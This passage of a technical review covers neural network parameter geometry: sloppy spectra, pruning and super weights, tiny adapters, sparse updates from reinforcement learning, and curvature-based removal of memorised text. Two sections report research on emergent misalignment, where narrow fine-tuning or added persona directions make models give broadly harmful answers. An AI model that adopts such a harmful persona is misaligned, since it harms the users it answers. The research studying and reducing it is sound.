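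K also has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX/n, which is the model's Fisher matrix if the noise variance is 1. This matrix depends only on the inputs, so all linear models trained on the same inputs have the same stiff directions, whatever their initial weights and targets.

Suppose that K has three modes, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that the learning rate is 0.5.

| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | Error left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
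|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Each tenfold increase in training time completes one more mode. In general, if each eigenvalue is smaller than the previous one by a factor of e^c, T steps complete about ln(2αT)/c modes, which gives one, two and three in the example. If each eigenvalue were half the previous one, 1,000 steps would complete about ten modes.

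The size of the initial weights determines how far apart the runs are. Let σ* be the typical size of the true weights, which generate the targets, and σ_w the typical size of the initial weights. Both contribute to the error in each mode in proportion to √λ. If σ* is 1, the targets contribute 1, 0.32 and 0.1 in the three modes. With σ_w = 0.1, all runs start close together, and their paths over the first 100 steps lie almost in a plane, with the third dimension accounting for only 0.4 per cent of the variance. With σ_w = 1, the runs start far apart, and the third dimension accounts for 13 per cent.

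*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* shows that the same division holds with many modes. The targets account for the few large dimensions of the surface, and the spread of initial weights accounts for the long tail of small ones. Longer training enlarges the tail. When σ* is more than about nine times σ_w, fewer than three dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance over a wide range of data and training times.

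A simple surface can also arise without unequal eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues were equal, every run would move straight towards the targets, so runs with a common starting point would trace a single line. Mao and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on artificial data. When training started near ignorance, ten dimensions captured 87 per cent of the stress, whether the data's eigenvalues spanned a wide range or were all equal. Unequal eigenvalues mattered more for networks that started far apart, because they made the networks' paths merge quickly. The common starting point therefore seems to explain at least as much of the low dimension as the data do.

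### Limited models and limited data

Classical sloppy models depend on only a few parameter directions because their flexibility is limited. Suppose a model's prediction is a smooth function of x between −1 and 1, and its power series converges out to x = R, where R > 1. The coefficient of xᵏ can then be at most a constant times R^(−k). If R = 2, the upper limit on the tenth-power term is about a thousandth of the limit on the constant term. The predictions therefore stay close to a low-degree polynomial, whatever the parameters.

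Deep networks have no such limit, since a large enough network can fit any labels, even random ones. The later paper therefore looks for the cause in the task. It reports that the eigenvalues of photographs, text and bird sounds are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very wide range. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment with ResNet20, shuffling the labels gave the same architecture a less sloppy spectrum, which also suggests that the cause is in the task.

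That experiment also shows that the linear theory leaves out the effect of the labels. Shuffling the labels does not change the images, so a linear model's Fisher matrix would stay the same. In a deep network, the Fisher matrix depends on the weights, and the weights that training finds depend on the labels. The theory extends to models that replace the dot products in K with another fixed measure of similarity between inputs. But the matrix corresponding to K in a deep network changes during training, and nobody can yet calculate those changes for a realistic network.

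### Shared geometry in language models

Picozzi looked for a shared geometry in ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. For each model, Picozzi measured how much the next-token probabilities differed between every pair of contexts in a common set, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 when using activations from the middle of the networks.

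Models can score highly on this test without giving the same probabilities, and for a typical context their probabilities differed substantially. The models are alike in which contexts they predict will have similar continuations. Much of this likeness follows from accuracy alone, since two models that predict a language well must both be close to its true probabilities. For pairs of models that divide text into the same tokens, Picozzi proves that their similarity guarantees a correlation of at least 0.61 to 0.67. The measured correlations were 0.76 to 0.83.

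To separate the effect of the language from that of the architecture, Picozzi trained three architectures on eight pairs of artificial languages with known probabilities and compared models of equal accuracy. Switching to the other language in a pair produced more than 99 per cent of the expected change in geometry, while switching architecture changed almost nothing. The ten pretrained models had little in common beyond the shared geometry. Their deviations from it overlapped, but only about 9 per cent of this overlap remained after comparison with a random baseline.

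This resembles universality in physics. Physicists can sometimes derive universality, but for networks it is an empirical claim. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested a form of this claim in *Invariance before structure*, using a small recurrent network with 500 fixed units and a trainable layer of ten units that compressed their activity to predict the next input. They varied five overall settings, such as the scale of the inputs, by up to 30 per cent, and measured how much information about the settings the trainable layer lost, from 0 (it kept as much as the fixed units) to 1 (it kept none).

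The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training. With scrambled targets it still rose to about 0.85, so some of the convergence did not come from learning the task. The experiment covers only a few overall settings, and individual weights may behave differently.

### Do networks also share directions in their weights?

Mao and colleagues also checked the weights of networks with the same architecture but different starting points, and found no small set of shared directions. The share of variance explained by the top few directions fell in proportion to the number of starting points. Symmetries are one reason to expect this, since two networks with the same hidden units in a different order make identical predictions with different weights.

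*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers, 50 versions of the language model LLaMA and 500 adapters for another, Mistral-7B. An adapter, or LoRA, is a pair of small matrices that modifies a weight matrix of a frozen model. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all the models, subtracted an average and found the directions along which the weights varied most.

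A few directions accounted for most of the variation. The researchers then rebuilt five vision transformers left out of the analysis, using only 16 directions per layer, and average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent. Each layer has its own directions and coefficients, so a model still needs many more than 16 numbers. In another test, they adapted a vision transformer to new tasks by training about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the 100-class version of CIFAR, compared with 92.8 with full training, and 90.1 per cent on a set of flower photographs, compared with 98.8.

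Critics objected that many of these models share an ancestor. The 500 adapters all modify the same model, and the LLaMA versions are fine-tuned, meaning their training continued from an existing model. The vision transformers came unfiltered from a public repository, where fine-tuned copies of a few popular models are common. Models with a shared ancestor start with the same weights and ordering of units, so they can share directions that independently trained networks would not. Their average may already be a working network, so a fair test of the 16 directions would compare the rebuilt models with that average alone.

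Even when networks start from the same model, how many directions they share depends on how they are trained. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares versions of one language model fine-tuned with different objectives. For several objectives, the ten leading directions of weight change were within about 10 degrees of those from ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights along different directions.

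The number of directions can also be small without any sharing. In *LoRASpace*, Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026) counted the directions needed to represent whole collections of adapters almost exactly, and expressed each count as a percentage of the number needed if no directions overlapped. The figure was about 62 per cent for 48 adapters trained on related language tasks and 96 per cent for a deliberately varied collection. It was only 46 to 57 per cent for three collections of adapters for image generators, but that reduction came largely from the limited width of the layers and from weak directions within each adapter. For example, a hundred unrelated adapters with 16 directions each have 1,600 in total, but in a layer 800 units wide they can span at most 800, or 50 per cent.

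The overlap between networks' free directions also has to be compared with chance. *Flat oceans* (2026) studies small networks that split off from a single training run and then trained separately. In most layers, the subspaces along which the networks could change freely overlapped strongly. Overlap here is the share of the smaller subspace that projects into the larger one. For two unrelated subspaces, this share equals, on average, the fraction of the whole space that the larger one fills, so large free subspaces overlap a lot by chance.

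The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from nine ResNet-50 image classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues describe as independently trained from scratch. Rebuilding them from shared directions reduced their average accuracy only from 81.0 to 77.9 per cent. But these are convolutional networks, and the positions within a filter have a fixed order that swapping units cannot change. A shared tendency to learn certain patterns, such as edges, can therefore be visible in the weights of independent networks. Units in a transformer's layers have no such order, so the result may not apply to transformers.

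Kaushik and colleagues compare only models with the same architecture, and they present their theory as motivation rather than proof. The theory shows when a shared subspace can be estimated reliably, but not that a small one exists. *Position* (2026), a paper about generating network weights with AI, calls the evidence "still preliminary".

*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a study of five independently trained GPT-2 models in which only 1 to 5 per cent of units counted as universal across the models. This figure could understate how similar the networks are, because they can spread the same computation over different combinations of units. Comparing stiff directions by their effects on the outputs is one way to avoid this problem. The samples-by-samples matrix that Bauer and colleagues used for ResNet20 has one row for each image and class, whatever the architecture, so its leading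 eigenvectors can be compared between networks even when their weights cannot be.

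## How few weights need to change to alter a whole behaviour?

The Hessian and the Fisher matrix predict the effects of small changes to the weights. One can also test the network directly by deleting or altering some of its weights. The results of these experiments at first seem to conflict. A language model can work almost as well without a third of its weights, yet deleting one particular weight can ruin it, and training 13 numbers can make it better at mathematics.

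### The cost of deleting a weight

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed a way to choose which weights to delete, or prune. Deleting a weight w means setting it to zero, which is a step of length |w|. At a minimum of the loss, this raises the loss by about

s = ½ h w²,

where h is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. They called s the weight's saliency. Simpler methods delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can have a high saliency if the loss curves steeply along it.

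Unlike the eigenvalues of the Hessian, saliency does not depend on the units of the weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with E[x²] = 1, the weights (3, 1) have diagonal Hessian entries 1 and 9, so both saliencies are 4.5. The equivalent weights (30, 0.1) have diagonal entries 0.01 and 900, and both saliencies are still 4.5. Deleting either weight makes the output zero and raises the loss by exactly 4.5, even though the weight of 0.1 looks negligible by size.

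The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss stays close to a parabola all the way from w to zero, and that deletions do not interact. Deleting both weights in this network also raises the loss by 4.5, because the output is already zero after the first deletion. The sum of the two saliencies predicts an increase of 9. The full Hessian includes the interaction but predicts 18, because the parabola is a poor approximation over such a long step.

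Saliency also does not account for how other weights could compensate for a deletion. Suppose f(x) = (a + b)x, with a = b = 1 and data that follow y = 2x. Deleting a alone raises the loss by ½, but deleting a and raising b to 2 leaves the loss unchanged. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the full Hessian to calculate how to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by size often delete the wrong weights.

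### How much of a language model can go

Studies of pruning usually measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that guessed uniformly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) cite earlier work in which pretrained transformers lost 30 to 50 per cent of their weights, without retraining, before performance collapsed.

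Newer methods remain close to saliency. One of them, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. Within a unit, this gives the same order as saliency if the loss is the squared error in the layer's output. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that Wanda and a related method, SparseGPT, kept perplexity close to the original for most models, while pruning by size did worst. One exception was Falcon 7B, where Wanda raised perplexity from 19.9 to 85.7.

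Deleting whole layers does damage sooner, because it removes each layer's most important weights along with the rest. *PIP* (2025) reports that the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, rose from 13.2 to 15.6 with 12.5 per cent of its layers deleted and to 35.3 with 31.2 per cent deleted. The measured damage also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that pruned models, when further trained as text encoders, which represent a text's meaning as a vector, performed nearly as well with 30 to 50 per cent of the original model removed.

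### Single weights that ruin a model

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that some language models depend on a few "super weights". Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment by setting these weights to zero in five models. They measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
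|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

A super weight is in the last matrix of an MLP block and produces an extremely large activation that later layers depend on. The same positions produce these activations whatever the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

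This is compatible with pruning because pruning deletes weights selectively. If half of OLMo-1B's weights were deleted at random, both super weights would survive only one time in four. Pruning by size keeps them because they are large, and each of the hundreds of millions of weights it deletes contributes very little. Those small contributions still add up, so performance eventually collapses as more are deleted.

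Size alone does not identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights of the same type in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not every language model has the weakness. But they did not search those models for activation spikes, the method Yu and colleagues had used to find super weights, so the models may have some elsewhere.

Weights that are vital to a model can also be poor ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top 100 to 8,192 candidate super weights in the OLMo models, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once. They argue that changing super weights alone breaks their coordination with the surrounding weights. A simpler explanation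 is that the steps were too large. All the runs used the same learning rate, and training along a stiff direction is stable only with small steps.

### Training along a few random directions

Deletion shows which weights a network needs. To find out how little one must add to change its behaviour, researchers restrict training to a few parameter directions. They start from a trained network with parameters θ₀, choose d random directions as the columns of a fixed matrix P, and train only the d distances z:

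θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Training can be limited to d numbers, each of which controls a fixed combination of changes to the weights, so every weight can move but not independently. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a chosen share of the performance of full training, usually 90 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues cite a study by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

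To see why random directions work, suppose a network has three parameters and its good solutions form a plane. A random line through the starting point will almost always cross that plane, because a plane imposes only one condition on the parameters. If the good solutions formed a line, which imposes two conditions, a random line would almost always miss it, but a random plane would cross it. Similarly, if a task imposes k conditions on a large network, about k random directions are usually enough, provided that the solutions are close by. The intrinsic dimension therefore estimates how many conditions a task adds to what the network already does, but it does not identify k special weights.

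### Thirteen trained numbers

LoRA adapters restrict training in a more structured way. They add the product AB of their two small matrices to a weight matrix W, where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. With r = 1 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training sets 8,192 numbers and changes nearly 17 million weights. Adapting every matrix in a model with eight billion parameters still takes about three million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

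W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest modes of W (two in the main experiments), and the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share. Each vᵢ is the distance the weights move along one direction in parameter space, and that direction includes changes to every matrix that shares vᵢ.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one. Several learning rates were tried for every adapter size, and the results were averaged over three runs. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 per cent to 91 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the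 model learns to imitate worked solutions, reached only 83 and 84 per cent with the same adapters.

Part of the gain may come from how the evaluation posed the problems and read the answers. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier study that gave the same untrained model a score of 88.2 per cent, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8. Gains were larger on harder problems. The average score across six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 when training changed 13 numbers, 53.2 when it changed 196, and 55.2 when it changed every parameter. The method worked best on large models and hardly improved small ones. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems.

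The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase of text, so they can hardly contain a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Such small updates cannot store many memorised answers, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this limit to prove guarantees about performance on new problems.

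### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to change few of a model's weights, even when all of them can be updated. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage of training. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 6 to 15 per cent.

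The "small subnetwork" of changed weights is small only relative to the whole model. In a model with eight billion parameters, 5 to 30 per cent is 400 million to 2.4 billion weights. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and the change to each matrix had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, so it was not confined to a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with all other weights frozen. The resulting models performed at least as well, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training. This is a loose tolerance, because most weights had moved by less than a tenth of that amount. With different random seeds, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 60 per cent, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

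Much of the sparsity in weight updates comes from rounding. Most models run with weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, or 26 times a typical training step of 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent were unchanged after rounding. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model was weak in the 32-bit copy and strongest in an 8-bit format.

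Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, and rounding does not explain the difference. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted the changed weights again with a test designed for the 16-bit format and still found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether the training text resembles what the model would generate. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same, whereas preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of small Fisher entries fits this pattern, since it also concerns text to which the model assigns high probability.

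Zhang and colleagues tested whether one can choose a useful subset of weights before training. They ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by their Fisher entries and trained only the top 0.1 per cent, or about 1.7 million weights. This gave 85 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights, and training the top 5 per cent gave 99 per cent. Random subsets of the same size did considerably worse, but the researchers caution that more than one subset may support learning.

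### Improving a model with random noise

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used random noise instead of gradient-based training. They added it to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often this improved performance on a task. Improvements were more common in larger models. Noise that helped with one task often hurt performance on others.

Some improvement is unsurprising, because half of all sufficiently small random changes should raise a score that varies smoothly and has a nonzero gradient. The size of the gains was unexpected. In their main method, Gan and Isola drew up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that worked best on training problems and took a majority vote of the resulting models. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation.

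Part of the gain comes from voting, since a single altered model did much worse than 50 together. Voting also raised the GSM8K accuracy of a small model trained by another method from 42.6 to 61.2 per cent. For a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 came from problems that the original model had got wrong. The method failed on networks without pretraining and on the smallest version of GPT-2.

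### Broad misalignment from a rank-one adapter

A small adapter can also change behaviour far beyond its training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed in the same year that a rank-one adapter was enough to produce it.

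Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and used another model to judge the answers. Harmful answers rose sharply. Training on about 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the change, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, so it is weak evidence that a little training can simply switch the behaviour back.

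### Switching a behaviour on and implementing it

"Few weights" can mean few trained numbers or few changed weights. The two counts differ enormously in most of these experiments.

| Intervention | Numbers set | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting super weights in OLMo-1B | 2 | 2 |
| TinyLoRA on Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | Nearly all in the adapted matrices |
| One rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B | Up to about 19,000 | Up to about 71 million |
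| One random change | A choice among 5,000 | All |
| Full reinforcement learning | Billions | About 4 to 32% by more than 0.00001 |

Neither count shows how many weights implement the behaviour, meaning how many take part in computing it. Consider a network

f(x) = s g(x) + (1 − s) h(x),

where s is a single parameter and g and h are networks with a million weights each. Changing s from 0 to 1 replaces the whole behaviour, but g's million weights compute the new one. While s is 0, every weight in g is exactly free because g has no effect on the output. A sensitivity analysis at that point would rank s as important and miss all the weights that compute the new behaviour.

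The evidence suggests that the small interventions work roughly this way. TinyLoRA and random noise both depend on a capable pretrained model, and they add very little information. For example, choosing one of 5,000 random changes takes about 12 bits. Different random directions and different subsets of weights can also produce similar improvements, which would be odd if a particular few weights implemented the behaviour.

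*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious. The activations differed mostly along a few directions, which were similar for four unrelated topics. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers harmful.

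The zero alone is not conclusive, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. But adding the directions showed that the original model could already produce the harmful behaviour. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients during fine-tuning left the share of harmful answers almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent against 26.7. Three attempts to remove the behaviour by editing the weights afterwards also failed. Apparently, many different weight changes can push the activations the same way. The experiments cover only one model, and they do not show which weights turn those activations into harmful answers.

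Even a simple behaviour may involve many weights. In Ji and colleagues' study of nested brackets, the 26 components of Pythia-1B that carry out the task contain at least 55 million parameters. The task may not need all of them, but nothing in the study suggests that a few would be enough.

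## Can a network be split into modes ranked by importance?

A behaviour that involves millions of weights could still depend mainly on a few combinations of them. To look for these combinations, researchers split the weights, or a table of measurements made on the network, into modes, which are ranked pieces that add up to the whole. The ranking may be by how large a piece is, how sharply the loss curves along it, or how strongly it responds to a change in the data. All three rankings come from linear algebra, while other methods learn the pieces by training.

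### Singular values measure size

A weight matrix W turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular input directions, the u's are perpendicular output directions, and all have length one. The σ's are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. An input of length one along v₁ produces an output of length σ₁ along u₁.

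The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all the squared weights, so each squared singular value measures how much of the matrix its mode accounts for. The first r modes together give the closest matrix of rank r, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *SMoA* (2026) uses in a proof about fine-tuning. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out.

This closeness is measured in the weights. The effect on behaviour also depends on how much the inputs vary along v and how much later layers respond to u. If no input has a component along v₁, deleting the largest mode does not change the output. Rescaling a rectified unit can also move a mode to the top of the ranking without changing any output.

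Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested the ranking on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) had already reported that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task.

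Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small modes. The difference could also arise because fine-tuning lets the model adapt to earlier deletions.

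### The curvature basis

A ranking by effect has to account for the inputs and the later layers. Suppose a layer multiplies its activations a by W, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the result. The gradient with respect to W is then the matrix gaᵀ, so each entry of the Fisher matrix is the average of a product of four numbers, two from g and two from a. For a 4,096 by 11,008 weight matrix, the Fisher matrix has about two quadrillion entries.

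K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, replaces the average of each product with a product of two averages:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ means that the large matrix contains every product of an entry of G and an entry of A. For the same weight matrix, G and A together have only about 138 million entries. *AI Engram* (2026) states that this factorization assumes that layers do not interact and that, within a layer, the activations are independent of the gradients. The first assumption is doubtful, since Granziol and Juarev found large interactions between the layers of a small Qwen model.

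Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use K-FAC to divide up the MLP matrices of trained models. They begin by running the model on a sample of its training data to estimate A and G, which they call covariances although they do not subtract the means. Let μⱼ be the eigenvalues of A, with eigenvectors qⱼ, and λᵢ the eigenvalues of G, with eigenvectors pᵢ. If these eigenvectors form the columns of U_A and U_G, then

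C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

gives the weights in the new coordinates. The coefficient Cᵢⱼ says how much of W consists of the piece pᵢqⱼᵀ, which reads the input along qⱼ and writes the output along pᵢ. In the K-FAC approximation, λᵢμⱼ is the curvature along that piece, and Merullo and colleagues call it the curvature mass. They sort the pairs by curvature mass, keep them from the top until they reach a chosen share of the total, and set the remaining coefficients to zero.

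The ranking does not depend on the coefficients. Optimal Brain Damage, the pruning method of Le Cun and colleagues, would estimate the increase in loss from deleting a piece as ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Deleting a piece with low curvature and a large coefficient can therefore increase the loss more than deleting one with high curvature and a small coefficient.

### Why memorised examples look both sharp and flat

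Earlier work had found that memorised examples are sharply curved, meaning that small changes to certain weights make the loss on such an example rise sharply. Merullo and colleagues found that memorisation as a whole lies in directions of low curvature. We can reconcile these findings using a layer with two inputs and two outputs.

Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 training examples, input 1 is either 1 or −1 and input 2 is 0. In the last example, which the network has memorised, input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 10. Averaged over all the data, A is diagonal, with entries of about 1 and 0.1. Let G also be diagonal, with entries 4 and 1 for every example. The eigenvectors are then the individual inputs and outputs, so each piece is a single weight and C equals W.

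| Weight | Value | Curvature on an ordinary example | Curvature on the memorised example | Average curvature | Share of curvature mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 73% |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 18% |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 2% |

The memorised example has a hundred times the curvature of an ordinary one, but along weights that no other example uses. Averaging over all 1,000 examples divides its curvature by 1,000, so those weights rank last. Keeping 90 per cent of the curvature mass deletes both weights from input 2, which removes the memorised example and leaves the layer's outputs on the other 999 unchanged. SVD ranks the modes in the opposite order. The memorised example's mode has a singular value of 3 and the other mode has a singular value of 1, so keeping only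 the larger would preserve the memorised example and ruin the outputs on the rest.

Averaging a Fisher matrix over examples dilutes each example's sharp directions but does not cancel them, although Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel. The rarer the example, the more its directions are diluted. If 100 of the 1,000 examples were copies of the memorised one, the average curvatures of its two weights would be 40 and 10, and those weights would rank first.

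### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60 per cent of the curvature mass in two matrices per layer. They tested the edited model on passages from the training data that the original model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and on famous quotations that they had not used to tune the edit. They also trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on images, 10 per cent of which had random labels for it to memorise. In this model they edited the first and last MLP blocks and kept 75 per cent of the curvature mass.

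| | Original | Curvature edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B: training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B: quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B: perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| Vision transformer: random labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Vision transformer: true labels given to those images | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
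| Vision transformer: accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

With a rival method, trained to suppress particular passages, the language model still recited 60 per cent of the quotations. But the SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the result does not show that curvature is needed. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the vision transformer and in a smaller OLMo model. The OLMo model still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotations after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit.

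Neither edit erases the memorised text completely. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the curvature-edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6. They also needed examples of memorised text to decide which layers to edit, although the ranking itself uses none.

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model's accuracy was 95 to 106 per cent of the original on logical reasoning tests, 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a source text, 74 to 86 per cent on questions where it had to recall the facts itself, and 66 to 74 per cent in mathematics. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one of these problems, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but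 added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The edit also affected rarer kinds of fact more. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy on one of the rarest, companies' chief executives, fell by 78 per cent. For arithmetic, Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the edit removed memorised sums or a precise mechanism that few inputs use. Either would have low average curvature, so a low rank does not show that a piece is dispensable.

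### Layers and data change the ranking

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ResNet20, which is small enough that they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained the network until it classified every image correctly. When they kept only the top 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on the photographs but below 30 per cent on the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off kept accuracy high on the photographs and low on the noise.

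For another network, 10 per cent of the photographs had wrong labels. When the Fisher matrix was computed from only the correctly labelled photographs, the top directions across all layers together favoured the true labels. When it included the mislabelled ones, this separation broke down, although some individual layers still showed it. This agrees with the two-input layer, where leaving out the memorised example reduces the curvature of its weights to zero. The cleanest ranking therefore requires knowing beforehand which examples are bad.

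Dilution may not be the whole explanation. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each image contributed to each mode in the first layer. Photographs contributed most to the top modes and noise images contributed most to the bottom ones, as dilution predicts. But correctly and wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum, even though the top modes treated them differently.

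They also solved a linear model that shows when deletion helps. Each example has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which the model can use to fit wrong labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training on n examples lowers the expected squared error by

V · d / (n − r − d − 1),

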